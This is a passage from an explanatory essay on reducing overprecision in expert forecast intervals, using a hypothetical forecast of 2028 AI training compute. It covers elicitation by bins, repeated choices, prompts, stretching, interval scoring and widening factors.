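These results can be consistent with the higher hit rates that Haran and colleagues found, because Hu and Simmons measured people's confidence in a single prediction, while Haran and colleagues measured how often an interval contained the truth. Suppose a fan predicts 24 points, puts the chance of being within 5 points at 60 percent, and gives 18 to 30 as her 90 percent interval. Her answers already conflict, because on a bell curve that interval implies an 83 percent chance of being within 5 points. After filling in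 the bins, she raises the 60 percent to 64, and the analyst derives a 90 percent interval of 12 to 36 from her bins. She has become more confident in her prediction even though her interval is now twice as wide. Both answers fit the same bins if 64 percent of the probability lies within 5 points of 24 and much of the rest is spread far from it.

Hu and Simmons themselves found that intervals from bins were wider than intervals people stated directly in most of the studies where they could compare the two. They don't consider interval width a good measure of confidence, partly because it hardly predicted whether people would bet on their forecasts (the correlations were at most 0.11 in absolute value, compared with 0.28 for people's stated confidence).

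For an analyst who needs a range for planning, the hit rate matters more than whether the expert feels confident. An expert may put 2 percent on an outcome she considers impossible only out of politeness, but overprecise people are wrong about what is impossible fairly often, so the 2 percent may still be an improvement. The analyst should not expect the exercise to make the expert more cautious in general, and should ask for any overall confidence rating before showing her the bins. All of Hu and Simmons's participants were non-experts recruited online, so the effect on specialists could differ.

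The evidence that bins teach people to give better intervals afterwards is also mixed. In Experiment 3, people who had already used bins gave direct intervals averaging 21 years wide, compared with 16 for those who had not. Hu and Simmons could not replicate this. In *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran reports later experiments where the benefit appeared under some conditions but not others. For example, when he varied how long people could look at a set of values, only those with a moderate amount of time gave better intervals later.

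### Bins for the compute forecast

The analyst has to design new bins for every quantity, which Haran calls rather cumbersome. Designing them is even harder when the quantity spans orders of magnitude. Haran and colleagues tested only bins of equal width, apart from the open-ended bins at the extremes. If the analyst divides the scale from zero to 10^30 operations into ten equal bins, each is 10^29 wide. The first bin then covers both today's largest known run and the fictitious expert's entire original 90 percent interval. If the expert puts 80 percent in that bin, the analyst can't tell whether she expects 10^27 operations or 9 x 10^28.

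Bins of equal width on a log scale avoid this. The table uses two bins for each order of magnitude, with boundaries rounded to 1 or 3 times a power of ten. The answers shown are invented.

| Largest training run of 2028 (operations) | Expert's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^27 | 1% | 1% |
| 10^27 to 3 x 10^27 | 3% | 4% |
| 3 x 10^27 to 10^28 | 8% | 12% |
| 10^28 to 3 x 10^28 | 30% | 42% |
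| 3 x 10^28 to 10^29 | 38% | 80% |
| 10^29 to 3 x 10^29 | 13% | 93% |
| 3 x 10^29 to 10^30 | 5% | 98% |
| Above 10^30 | 2% | 100% |

The 5th percentile is one-eighth of the way through the third bin, which holds 8 percent of the probability and has 4 percent below it. If the probability is evenly spread on the log scale within each bin, the 5th percentile is 3 x 10^27 times (10/3)^(1/8), or 3.5 x 10^27. The 95th percentile is two-fifths of the way through the seventh bin, at 4.9 x 10^29. The upper end of this 90 percent interval is about 140 times the lower end, compared with 10 times for the interval she gave directly. Haran and colleagues' method gives a similar interval, 3 x 10^27 to 3.8 x 10^29, with 4 percent of the probability below it and 6 percent above.

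She has also put only 68 percent in the two bins from 10^28 to 10^29, the interval she said she was 90 percent sure of. The bins may have made her think of outcomes she had overlooked, or she may have felt obliged to put something in each of the six bins outside her interval. The analyst can check by asking only how likely the run is to be between 10^28 and 10^29. An answer close to 90 percent would suggest that the number of bins caused much of the drop.

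Either spacing also gives experts a hint about where the answer lies. An expert who spread her probability evenly over the eight bins in the table would have a median of 3 x 10^28. With ten equal bins from zero to 10^30, her median would be 5 x 10^29, about 17 times higher. The outermost bins can also act as hints, like the preset ends of a slider. The analyst can measure these effects by giving half the panel a different layout, for example one that merges the three lowest bins and splits the top one. If the two halves give very different intervals, the layout is probably influencing their answers.

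### Building a range from repeated choices

Welsh and colleagues' method, More-Or-Less Elicitation, starts with a range wide enough to include any reasonable answer and narrows it as the expert rules values out. This avoids asking the expert for a range or a probability distribution.

1. Software picks two values at random from the range and asks which is closer to the truth.
2. The expert chooses one and says how confident she is, from 50 percent (guessing) to 100 percent (certain).
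3. If she is certain, the software removes every value closer to the one she rejected. For example, if she is certain that 100 is closer than 200, it removes everything above 150.
4. After ten rounds, the values that remain form her range.

The software calculates a best guess from the expert's less certain answers. If she prefers 200 to 100 with 70 percent confidence, it records 170, which is 70 percent of the way from 100 to 200. It then averages these figures over the rounds, leaving out any round in which the two values lie outside the final range.

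Welsh and colleagues' circle-counting experiment, described in the previous section, partly tested this method. In a later analysis of 31 of the students, ranges from repeated choices contained the true number about 85 percent of the time, compared with less than 30 percent for three methods in which students stated a range directly. This result is much less impressive than it sounds because the ranges from repeated choices were so wide. The software started them at 0 to 400, and they were still 264 wide on average at the end, compared with 72 to 84 for the direct methods. The screen always showed between 100 and 300 circles, so a fixed range 264 wide, from 68 to 332, would have contained the true number every time.

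The best guesses are better evidence for the method, because they correlated at 0.64 with the true number, while estimates from the direct methods had almost no correlation with it. The students looked at the circles longer when making repeated choices, which may explain some of the improvement. Welsh and colleagues report that the method also reduced overconfidence in general-knowledge questions and in forecasts of quantities such as share prices.

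The final range contains every value the expert hasn't ruled out with certainty, so it is not a 90 percent interval. The analyst would still have to ask her how likely it is to contain the truth. The method also needs changing for training compute, because "closer" is ambiguous when values differ by orders of magnitude. A run of 10^29 operations is closer to 10^27 than to 10^30 on a linear scale, but closer to 10^30 on a log scale. If the software draws values evenly from a linear scale that ends at 10^30, nine out of ten will be above 10^29. It would be better to draw values evenly on a log scale and ask whether the run will be above or below the log-scale midpoint of each pair, which for 10^27 and 10^30 is 3.2 x 10^28.

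## Prompts, bets, training and automatic stretching

An analyst who already has an expert's interval can challenge it instead of starting again with bins or repeated choices. Suppose the expert has said she is 90 percent sure that the largest training run of 2028 will use between 10^28 and 10^29 operations. The analyst can ask her how she might be wrong, ask whether she would bet on her range, or show her a wider range and ask for probabilities.

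### Explaining a miss

The analyst might ask the expert to explain a miss: "Imagine it is January 2029, and the largest run of 2028 used more than 10^29 operations. What happened?" The analyst then asks the same question supposing the largest run used fewer than 10^28, and finally asks whether the expert wants to move either end of her range. Psychologists call this a counterfactual prompt. It should help if Moore is right that people overlook ways they could be wrong.

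The idea comes from experiments with two-choice questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard the rest. They had people list reasons for and against both answers before choosing one and rating their confidence. Considering the evidence against an answer made people less overconfident. But contrary evidence is easy to use in a two-choice question, because a reason against one answer is a reason for the other. An interval can be wrong in two directions and by any amount, so an expert with a reason to expect a larger training run still has to decide how far to raise the upper end.

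### Betting on the range

The analyst might offer the expert a bet: "You can win $1,000 if the largest run falls inside your range, or you can spin a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. Which would you choose?" If she prefers the wheel, she must think her range is less than 90 percent likely to contain the answer, so she should widen it until she has no preference. If she prefers to bet on her range, she should narrow it. To find out which end to move, the analyst can ask about each end separately, using a wheel that pays 19 times in 20.

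At best, a bet makes the expert's range match her beliefs, which may themselves be wrong. Suppose, as in the example about Cesarini's frequency question, that someone expects 60 percent of her intervals to contain the true value, but only 40 percent do. If the wheel leads her to widen every interval until she is 90 percent sure of it, then, assuming a bell curve, the intervals will become almost twice as long and the hit rate will rise to 69 percent. The remaining 21-point gap from 90 percent is overprecision that she isn't aware of, so she would willingly bet on intervals that are still too narrow.

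### The Turin experiment

In *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016) tried both kinds of prompt on 110 students at the Polytechnic University of Turin. All had taken a statistics course, and the best scorer won €100. Five questions were about the environment, such as how much sea-level rise the UN's climate panel expected over the next 100 years, and five were general knowledge, such as the area of Italy.

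The students first gave a lowest and a highest value that they were "absolutely sure" the answer lay between. Those in the fixed-probability groups then gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. In the fixed-value groups, the experimenters marked points 10, 50 and 90 percent of the way along the range, and the students said how likely the true value was to be below each one.

In each format, half of the groups received a counterfactual prompt to think of an explanation for a true value beyond either end. Students who could think of one had to move that end outwards. The other groups considered a hypothetical bet on each end, in which they would pay €100 if the true value was beyond it and receive €1 if it was not. Students who refused a bet had to move that end.

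These terms are much harsher than the wheel's. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 101, so a student who took both bets was claiming to be about 98 percent sure of the full range. Anyone who dislikes losing money might refuse even at that level of confidence. The bets produced significantly fewer revisions than the counterfactual prompts did, even though such harsh terms should have produced many. Across both prompts, students moved one or both ends in only 262 of 824 cases, or 32 percent.

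The 90 percent ranges missed the true value half the time, and the prompts had no overall effect on the number of misses. After the revisions, students in the fixed-value groups had slightly fewer misses than those in the fixed-probability groups, and students given counterfactual prompts had slightly fewer than those offered bets. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

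The 50 percent hit rate also overstates how well the students did. Ferretti and colleagues excluded 107 answers in which the whole range was more than three times the true value or less than a third of it. Counting these misses would lower the hit rate to about 44 percent. Some may have been mistakes about units. The experimenters dropped a tenth question, on the slope of a city square in centimetres, because many students seemed to have answered in metres. But an expert can easily be wrong about training compute by more than a factor of three without confusing units, and such large misses matter most.

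The prompts may have had so little effect partly because they applied to the extremes, which only partly determine a 90 percent range. Suppose a student's lowest value is 20 and her 10th percentile is 40. Linear interpolation puts her 5th percentile at 30. If a prompt persuades her to lower her lowest value to 10, her 5th percentile falls only to 25 unless she also changes her 10th. An analyst who wants a wider 90 percent interval should therefore ask about the 5th and 95th percentiles directly.

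Finally, the experimenters asked which side of the median each student would rather bet on. Someone who believes her median should have no preference. In 395 of the 824 cases the student did have one, and the experimenters asked her to move the median until she had none. In the fixed-probability groups, 106 of these changes brought the median closer to the truth and 57 took it further away. In the fixed-value groups, where the experimenters had calculated the median from the students' probabilities, 95 changes brought it closer and 96 took it further away. The question is quick to ask and seems worthwhile when the expert has stated her own median, but it corrects only the interval's centre, not its width.

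### Stretching the range and asking again

Earlier studies by Seaver and colleagues and by Abbas and colleagues found that people were better calibrated when they answered fixed-value questions. Ferretti and colleagues think the benefit was smaller in Turin because the students judged points inside ranges they had set themselves, which were already too narrow. They suggest that the analyst supply the range, although people might then treat it as a hint about the answer.

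In automatic stretching, the analyst widens the expert's range by a preset factor, shows her the result and asks for her distribution again. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (2022), by Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, compares this with bets and counterfactual prompts in two experiments on general-knowledge questions. Bets and counterfactuals again did little to reduce overprecision, while automatic stretching reduced it more.

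For the compute forecast, the analyst might double the length of the expert's range on a log scale, from 10^28 to 10^29 out to 3.2 x 10^27 to 3.2 x 10^29. The expert then answers fixed-value questions about points along the wider range. Her answers here are invented.

| "How likely is the largest run to be below..." | Expert's answer |
|---|---|
| 3.2 x 10^27 | 2% |
| 10^28 | 12% |
| 3.2 x 10^28 | 50% |
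| 10^29 | 86% |
| 3.2 x 10^29 | 96% |

Interpolating on the log scale gives a 5th percentile of 4.5 x 10^27 and a 95th percentile of 2.8 x 10^29. The high end of her new interval is about 63 times the low end, compared with 10 times before the stretch and 100 times for the stretched range. If she had answered 5 percent for 10^28 and 95 percent for 10^29, her interval would have stayed the same, and the analyst would know she had considered wider possibilities and rejected them. She can also move probability to one side only, which a mechanical stretch can't do.

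These results fit poorly with Jon Baron's view, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, that mathematical fixes won't work consistently but some psychological ones might help a lot. The prompts that relied entirely on further thought did worst. But stretching with new answers is partly psychological, because the expert has to think about values she had left out.

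In the same post, Gelman notes that people who know intervals tend to be too narrow may already have widened theirs, so widening them again could make them too wide. He suggests starting with an intuitive range, without trying hard to hit a particular probability, and widening that. An analyst who plans to stretch an expert's range should therefore ask for it before explaining why it needs stretching. This gets harder after the first question, because an expert who expects the analyst to double her range may halve it first.

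### What general-knowledge questions can show

General-knowledge questions let experimenters compare prompts quickly, because the answers are already known and everyone gets the same questions. If a prompt barely changes people's ranges for the area of Italy, an analyst shouldn't assume it will fix their ranges for training compute.

Counterfactual prompts might still work better for forecasts of AI quantities. A student asked why Italy might be larger than her highest value can say little except that she may have misremembered, whereas an expert asked why training compute might exceed her range can describe a government project or a cheaper kind of chip. Tests on general knowledge may therefore underestimate how much the prompts help with forecasts. Even the Turin question about sea level required recalling a report's prediction rather than making one.

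The stretching result may not carry over to AI quantities either. A factor that works for students' guesses about geography could be too small for AI revenue and too large for a benchmark score already near its ceiling. An analyst would need calibration questions about AI to choose a factor.

The format in which experts answer could also matter. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* pools 16 elicitations of 169 experts on the cost of energy technologies in 2030 and finds that answering in person affects how confident experts are. The Turin students worked on a screen, where it is easy to reply that no explanation comes to mind, whereas an interviewer can wait or ask again.

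### Training and feedback

Training is meant to improve the expert's first answer, so the analyst has less to correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. One long quiz with good feedback may therefore provide most of the benefit.

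The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. One proposed explanation for the failures is that people don't recognise that a skill learned on general questions also applies in their own field. Adjusting ranges and filling in bins don't reliably improve the intervals people give directly afterwards, either. An analyst who wants 90 percent intervals for training compute should therefore have experts practise giving 90 percent intervals for AI quantities, such as the cost of past training runs they haven't looked up.

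Feedback on the forecasts themselves usually comes too late. Weather forecasters, who are remarkably well calibrated, are an exception because they get feedback almost every day. Ferretti and colleagues left feedback out of their Turin experiment because decision analysts often work on one-off decisions with long horizons. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments and forecasts* describes the use of calibration training at a grantmaker whose work depends partly on forecasts about advanced AI. The grantmaker estimates a 10 percent chance that a certain kind of technology will arrive within 20 years. Its staff can't wait that long for feedback, so they have to practise on other questions.

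If an expert learns from feedback on the first ten calibration questions, her hit rate on those ten no longer shows how well calibrated she is. The analyst should measure her hit rate on new questions after the training and before asking for the forecasts. Experts may also respond differently to the same training. *Incentives to learn calibration* (Dargnies and Hollard) reports that incentives to learn affected men and women differently.

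Some training is designed to make people less confident by changing the task while they are doing it. In *The effect of challenging people's fundamental assumptions about a task*, Yuviler-Gavish, Faran and Berman (2023) had 120 students predict which of two sets of cards a computer player would choose. The player always chose the red set for the first 60 rounds. For about half the students, it then switched to purple without warning. Some students also read explanations of why people's decisions are limited by what they know.

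Yuviler-Gavish and colleagues call the surprise switch an effective way to reduce overprecision, but they measured response times, not intervals or hit rates. Students who saw the switch took no longer to make their predictions. Once they had worked out the new rule, they paused for 0.8 seconds after seeing each result, compared with 0.6 seconds for students whose player had not switched. The explanations lengthened this pause slightly in the first 60 rounds, but not afterwards. A longer pause could mean that students were less sure of themselves, or just that they were checking whether the player had switched again. The groups did not differ significantly on a follow-up task. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that surprising experts would make their intervals wider or better.

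### Briefing the expert

Counterfactual prompts require an expert to think of possibilities she has overlooked, which she may be unable to do. Savage and colleagues tried supplying such possibilities. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on the policy, economic and social factors that might shape a technology gave wider intervals than those who received no help. Savage and colleagues propose going back and forth between technical experts and people who understand public policy and how technologies spread.

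In a briefing on training compute, an electricity specialist might explain how long it takes to connect a large data centre to the grid, and an investor might explain what would make lenders withdraw. A chip designer could easily leave both factors out of her forecast. Widening the intervals helps only if they were too narrow, though, and a briefing could also pull everyone's estimates in the same direction if, for example, it covers four causes of delay and only one of faster growth.

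### Prompts for quantities that span orders of magnitude

No published experiment appears to have tested these prompts on quantities that span orders of magnitude, so the versions below are inferences from evidence on other kinds of questions.

The analyst can ask the expert for one story at ten times her median and another at a tenth of it, instead of asking about values just beyond her range. Her median of 3.2 x 10^28 operations gives 3.2 x 10^29 and 3.2 x 10^27. The largest known run used 5 x 10^26 operations and 30 months remain, so compute would have to grow about 13-fold a year to reach the higher figure and about twofold a year to reach the lower one. The historical rate is fivefold. The analyst might say, "Suppose the largest run grew 13-fold a year until the end of 2028. Who paid for it, where did the electricity come from, and why did others not see it coming?" For the second story,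 the analyst would ask what held growth to twofold a year.

After both stories, the analyst asks how likely each outcome is. Suppose the expert gives a 4 percent chance of a run above 3.2 x 10^29. Her original 95th percentile of 10^29 left a 5 percent chance of anything higher, so only 1 percent remains for runs between those two numbers. Her answers therefore imply that a run far above her range is four times as likely as one moderately above it. Few people would accept that once they saw it, so the analyst has a specific reason to ask her to raise her 95th percentile.

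A vivid story can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is, which is one reason to ask for stories in both directions. Half the panel could start with the high story and half with the low one, so the analyst can see whether the order matters.

A factor of ten is too large for some quantities, such as next year's world GDP. If the expert's range already extends more than tenfold on either side of her median, both stories would fall inside it, and the analyst should choose more extreme values. For a share that could become large, the analyst can multiply and divide the odds by ten, so a median of 30 percent leads to stories at 81 percent and 4 percent.

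Stretching should also work by ratios, because doubling the expert's original range on a linear scale would push its low end below zero. The two ways to stretch by a ratio affect narrow ranges very differently. If an expert knows a company's revenue to within a width ratio of 1.2, dividing the low end by 3 and multiplying the high end by 3 would raise the ratio to about 11, while doubling the range's length on a log scale would raise it only to 1.44. Doubling the length is safer for a panel that answers both kinds of question, because it preserves the expert's sense of which quantities she knows well.

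An analyst can test a stretch on the panel by applying it to a random half of the calibration questions and asking the experts to answer the other half again without it. That would separate the effect of the wider range from the effect of a second look. If the stretched half has more hits, the analyst should also check that the experts widened their ranges most on the questions where their medians were furthest from the truth, because widening every range equally would also raise the hit rate but take no further thought.

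## Scoring, widening and combining the answers

Once the experts have given their final answers, the analyst can score their intervals, correct the widths and combine them into one forecast. Hit rate alone isn't enough to score them, because an expert who knows nothing can get a hit rate of exactly 90 percent by giving absurdly wide intervals for nine questions and an absurdly narrow one for the tenth.

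### The interval score

The interval score penalizes both width and misses. For a 90 percent interval from l to u and a true value y, it is

(u − l) + 20 × (l − y, if y is below l) + 20 × (y − u, if y is above u).

Lower scores are better. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* uses a weighted version of the score that combines several intervals and the median. If the analyst reports the three terms separately, readers can see whether an expert scores badly because of wide ranges, overestimates or underestimates.

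The multiplier of 20 gives the expert a reason to be honest. Raising her high end by one unit adds one unit to her penalty for width, but takes 20 off her penalty for missing if the true value is higher still. This helps her on average only if she thinks the chance of a higher value is more than 1 in 20, so her best choice is her real 95th percentile. Scores that reward honesty this way are called proper. For other confidence levels, the multiplier is 2 divided by the share left outside the interval, so an 80 percent interval has a multiplier of 10.

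The table shows scores for the running example, a 90 percent interval of 10^28 to 10^29 operations for the largest training run of 2028. The scores in the last column come from the same formula applied to base-ten logarithms, so the interval runs from 28 to 29.

| True value | Score on the plain scale | Score on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 x 10^27 (half the low end) | 1.9 x 10^29 | 7.0 |
| 5 x 10^28 (inside) | 9 x 10^28 | 1.0 |
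| 2 x 10^29 (double the high end) | 2.1 x 10^30 | 7.0 |

On a linear scale, the penalty for missing by a factor of 2 is eleven times as large when the truth is above the interval as when it is below.

On the plain scale, the total also depends almost entirely on the largest quantity. Suppose the expert and a colleague also forecast the largest run by a university. The expert says 10^24 to 10^25, and the truth is 10^26, ten times her high end. Her colleague's interval, 3 x 10^25 to 3 x 10^26, contains the truth. Both their intervals for the largest run overall contain the truth, but the colleague's is slightly wider, from 10^28 to 1.1 x 10^29. On the plain scale, the expert wins with a total of 9.2 x 10^28 to her colleague's 1.0 x 10^29, because her tenfold miss adds less than her colleague's extra width on the larger quantity. On the log scale, the colleague wins with 2 to the expert's 22.

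### Scoring on a log scale

Epidemiologists have the same problem, since infections can rise a thousandfold in one wave. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) compared the two scales in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, using seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. On the plain scale, a forecast ten times larger typically had a score about seven times worse, so large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the averages. On the log scale, the size of a forecast made little difference to its score.

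The choice of scale rarely changed which model did best on a single forecast, but it changed the models' average scores considerably. The plain scale mostly penalized models that predicted further growth after a peak. The log scale gave more weight to missing the start of a new wave, when the numbers were still small.

Bosse and colleagues also point out that scoring on a log scale treats overestimates and underestimates of a growth rate equally. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year for three years, to 125 times today's level. A forecast of 2.5-fold annual growth gives about 16 times today's level, and a forecast of tenfold growth gives 1,000 times. Both forecasts get the annual growth wrong by a factor of 2, so their errors are equal on the log scale, but on the plain scale the high forecast's error is eight times as large.

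The analyst has to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. Taking the logarithm of the score instead shrinks large penalties far more than small ones, which favours overprecise forecasters. In simulations by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models did best under that rule.

Quantities that can be zero need a small constant added first, such as 1 for a count of AI models. The constant has little effect on values more than five times its size, but it can change rankings. When Bosse and colleagues used 0.001, the smallest locations received the most weight.

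A log scale isn't always the better choice. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) consider it desirable to give large outbreaks extra weight because they matter most for public health. A utility planning power stations might likewise care more about an error of 10 gigawatts than about an error of a factor of 2. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both the log and the original scale.

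*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) goes further and questions any score that can rank two forecasters differently when the scale changes. The logarithmic score ranks forecasters the same way on both scales because it uses only the probability density each one gave to the true value. However, it needs a complete distribution and penalizes occasional bad misses very severely. If an expert has given only three fractiles, the analyst would have to invent the tails, which determine the size of those penalties.

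### What a good score can hide

Interval scores at different confidence levels aren't comparable. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) gives an example in which the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An honest 90 percent interval has an expected score of 0.95, while an honest 2 percent interval, from 0.49 to 0.51, has an expected score of 0.51. Lower scores are better, so an expert who can choose her confidence level, as in the four-step procedure of Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, can improve her expected score by choosing a very low one. The analyst can prevent this by converting every answer to a 90 percent interval before scoring.

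Even at a fixed level, a forecast's narrowness can partly offset the penalty for its misses. Cooke shows this with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the idea of the interval score to a whole distribution. Suppose again that the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, and another from 0.3 to 0.7. The first treats 30 percent of the outcomes as impossible and the second 60 percent, yet both have an expected CRPS of 0.197. An expert who spread her probability evenly over the whole range would get a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.167, so the correct distribution still scores best. But the analyst can't tell from the scores which of the other two experts was more overprecise.

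*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compares five measures on 6,864 estimates by 530 experts from Cooke's panels to see how much the choice of measure matters. Each measure tests whether the true values fall where an expert's distributions imply they should. Four of them need a complete distribution, so the researchers built one from the experts' fractiles in two ways, with flat steps and with a smooth, flexible curve called the Metalog.

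| Measure | Experts who pass at the 5 percent level, flat steps | Experts who pass, smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke's chi-square test | 27% | 27% |
| CRPS, adapted to measure calibration | 32% | 18% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 58% | 49% |
| Cramér-von Mises | 62% | 48% |
| Anderson-Darling | 46% | 17% |

The same experts look mostly acceptable or mostly overprecise depending on the measure. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises tests give little weight to the tails, where overprecision shows. Cooke's test gives the same result in both columns because it uses only the ranges between the fractiles that the experts themselves stated. That is a good reason to prefer it when the tails are guesswork.

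The adapted CRPS misses directional error and rewards intervals that are too wide. It converts each true value to a percentile of the expert's distribution and scores how far that percentile is from the 50th. An expert whose true values all fall just above her median therefore gets an excellent score. This criticism doesn't apply to the ordinary CRPS that Bosse and colleagues used, which penalizes width.

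### A widening factor from calibration questions

An analyst who knows an expert's hit rate can calculate how much wider the expert's intervals should be. If the expert's 90 percent intervals contain the truth half the time, then, assuming a normal distribution, they extend only 0.674 standard deviations each way instead of 1.645. They should therefore be about 2.4 times as wide (1.645/0.674).

For training compute, the analyst applies the factor on the log scale. The expert's interval runs from 10^28 to 10^29, which is 0.5 orders of magnitude either side of 10^28.5. Multiplying 0.5 by 2.44 gives 1.22, so the new interval runs from 10^27.28 to 10^29.72, or about 1.9 x 10^27 to 5.2 x 10^29. Applying the same factor on the plain scale would put the low end at minus 5.5 x 10^28, which is impossible because compute can't be negative.

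| Hit rate on calibration questions | Widening factor | New 90 percent interval | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 7.2 x 10^27 to 1.4 x 10^29 | 19 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 5.1 x 10^27 to 2.0 x 10^29 | 39 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 3.3 x 10^27 to 3.0 x 10^29 | 90 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.9 x 10^27 to 5.2 x 10^29 | 275 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 8.5 x 10^26 to 1.2 x 10^30 | 1,370 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 2.3 x 10^26 to 4.3 x 10^30 | 18,600 |

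The interval in the last row extends below 5 x 10^26, the size of the largest known run. The record can't fall, so the analyst should cut the interval off there.

A few calibration questions give only a rough estimate of the widening factor. If an expert gets five hits out of ten, her long-run hit rate could plausibly be between 22 and 78 percent, which puts the factor between 1.3 and 5.8. With 20 hits out of 40, the factor is still between about 1.8 and 3.5. The ratio of an interval's upper end to its lower end is raised to the power of this factor, so even the second range would turn a ratio of 10 into anything from about 60 to 3,000.

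The factor is also based on a normal distribution. With a Cauchy distribution it would be 6.3, and the intervals that Yaniv and Foster's participants gave needed far more widening than a normal distribution implied.

The analyst can use the sizes of the misses instead of assuming a shape. For each calibration question, she divides the log-scale distance from the expert's median to the true value by the distance from the median to the end of the interval on that side. A ratio of 1 means the truth fell on the boundary, and a ratio of 3 means the interval needed to reach three times as far. If the expert answered 19 questions, widening the next interval by the second-largest ratio gives it a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, provided that the new question is like the old ones. With only ten questions, the analyst needs the largest ratio to reach 90 percent, so a single bad miss determines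 how much she widens the interval.

Whatever the method, the analyst should check the factor on questions she didn't use to estimate it. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) calls for the same check on epidemic models.

### One factor for everyone, or one for each expert

Gelman's rule from December 2025 needs no calibration questions because it assumes the forecaster is like the average person. If an intuitive range has a 33 percent chance of containing the truth, it extends 0.43 standard deviations on either side of the center of a bell curve. A 50 percent interval extends 0.67, so the rule widens the intuitive range by a factor of about 1.5. A 90 percent interval would need a factor of 3.8.

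If the compute expert's range is no better than an intuitive one, Gelman's assumption gives an interval of 3.9 x 10^26 to 2.6 x 10^30. That is too wide for an expert who usually has a hit rate of 60 percent, whose range needs widening by a factor of only 2. The rule is most useful when the analyst knows nothing about the forecaster, or when people correct their own guesses.

Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, estimate three correction factors from each expert's record. One multiplies her median, and the other two multiply the distances from the median to the low and high ends of her interval. The method is Bayesian. It starts with a broad range of possible values for each factor, narrows that range as the calibration answers come in, and carries the remaining uncertainty into the final interval.

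In their example, an expert estimated how many radar-tracked objects were put into orbit in each of 26 years. Eighteen of the true counts fell outside his 90 percent intervals, 12 below and 6 above. By the model's estimate, his medians should be multiplied by about 0.4, the distances from the median to the lower bound by about 2, and the distances from the median to the upper bound by nearly 8. For the following year, he had given a median of 712 and an interval of 572 to 865. The correction changed the median to 335 and the interval to 2 to 1,490.

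That correction may well be justified, but it leaves little of the expert's original forecast. The 26 past counts ranged from 12 to 823. If the new year was like the earlier ones, that range had about a 93 percent chance of containing the new count (25/27, by the formula for remembered cases), and it is little more than half as wide as the corrected interval. When an expert's forecast needs this much correction, the analyst may do better to use the historical record directly.

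Clemen and Lichtendahl prefer a version that treats the seven experts in the study as members of one population, so that each expert's record also informs the corrections for the others. This version can also correct an expert who has no record. For example, it would change a hypothetical new expert's interval of 400 to 500, with a median of 450, to 38 to 1,202, with a median of 417. This is a more careful form of Gelman's rule because it bases the assumed overprecision on people answering similar questions.

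Their model multiplies plain distances, which is why the corrected low ends pile up near zero. For training compute, an analyst could work with ratios instead. Suppose an expert's record suggests that her medians are half what they should be and that, on the log scale, her intervals should extend twice as far below the median and three times as far above it. Her median of 3.2 x 10^28 becomes 6.3 x 10^28. Her low end moves from a factor of 3.2 below the median to a factor of 10 below, at 6.3 x 10^27. Her high end moves from a factor of 3.2 above the median to a factor of 32 above, at 2 x 10^30.

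### When widening is the wrong cure

Widening every interval by the same factor works badly if the estimates are consistently too high or too low. Suppose an expert's interval for compute is the right length, but its centre is too low by a factor of 3.2, and the correct interval is 3.2 x 10^28 to 3.2 x 10^29. Her interval then has a 50 percent chance of containing the true value. An analyst who looks only at the hit rate will widen it by a factor of 2.4 on a log scale, which raises the chance to 99 percent but makes the upper bound 275 times the lower bound. Shifting the interval upwards instead would have given a 90 percent chance, with an upper bound only 10 times the lower bound.

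The calibration questions can reveal a directional error if the analyst counts high and low misses separately, although small samples mislead here too. If an expert with no directional error misses five times, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five misses fall on the same side. Shifting the expert's intervals also helps only if the error carries over to the new question. That is doubtful for AI forecasts, since participants in the 2025 survey put revenue too low and public concern too high.

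Experts may also have widened their answers already, and the analyst can use the interval score to weigh that risk. If the compute expert's real hit rate is 50 percent, widening lowers her expected log-scale score from 5.4 to 3.1. If she is already calibrated, widening raises it from 1.3 to 2.4. The improvement in the first case is about twice the harm in the second, so by this measure the factor of 2.4 is worth applying if the analyst thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the expert is that overprecise. A smaller factor would do less harm if she is calibrated.

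The statistician Leonard Savage had a deeper objection, which Clemen and Lichtendahl quote and admit they can't fully answer. An expert who suspects that the analyst will adjust her answers may adjust them first, which puts them both on "the escalator to perdition". Automatic stretching at least lets her see the wider range and respond to it. If she doesn't accept the wider range, the analyst can publish her own interval next to the corrected one.

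### Averaging fractiles or averaging probabilities

Most elicitations involve several experts, and how the analyst combines their answers also affects the width of the resulting interval. The simplest method is to average their fractiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example in which one expert's 90 percent interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the fractiles gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. The alternative is to average, at each value, the probabilities the experts assign to the quantity being below it.

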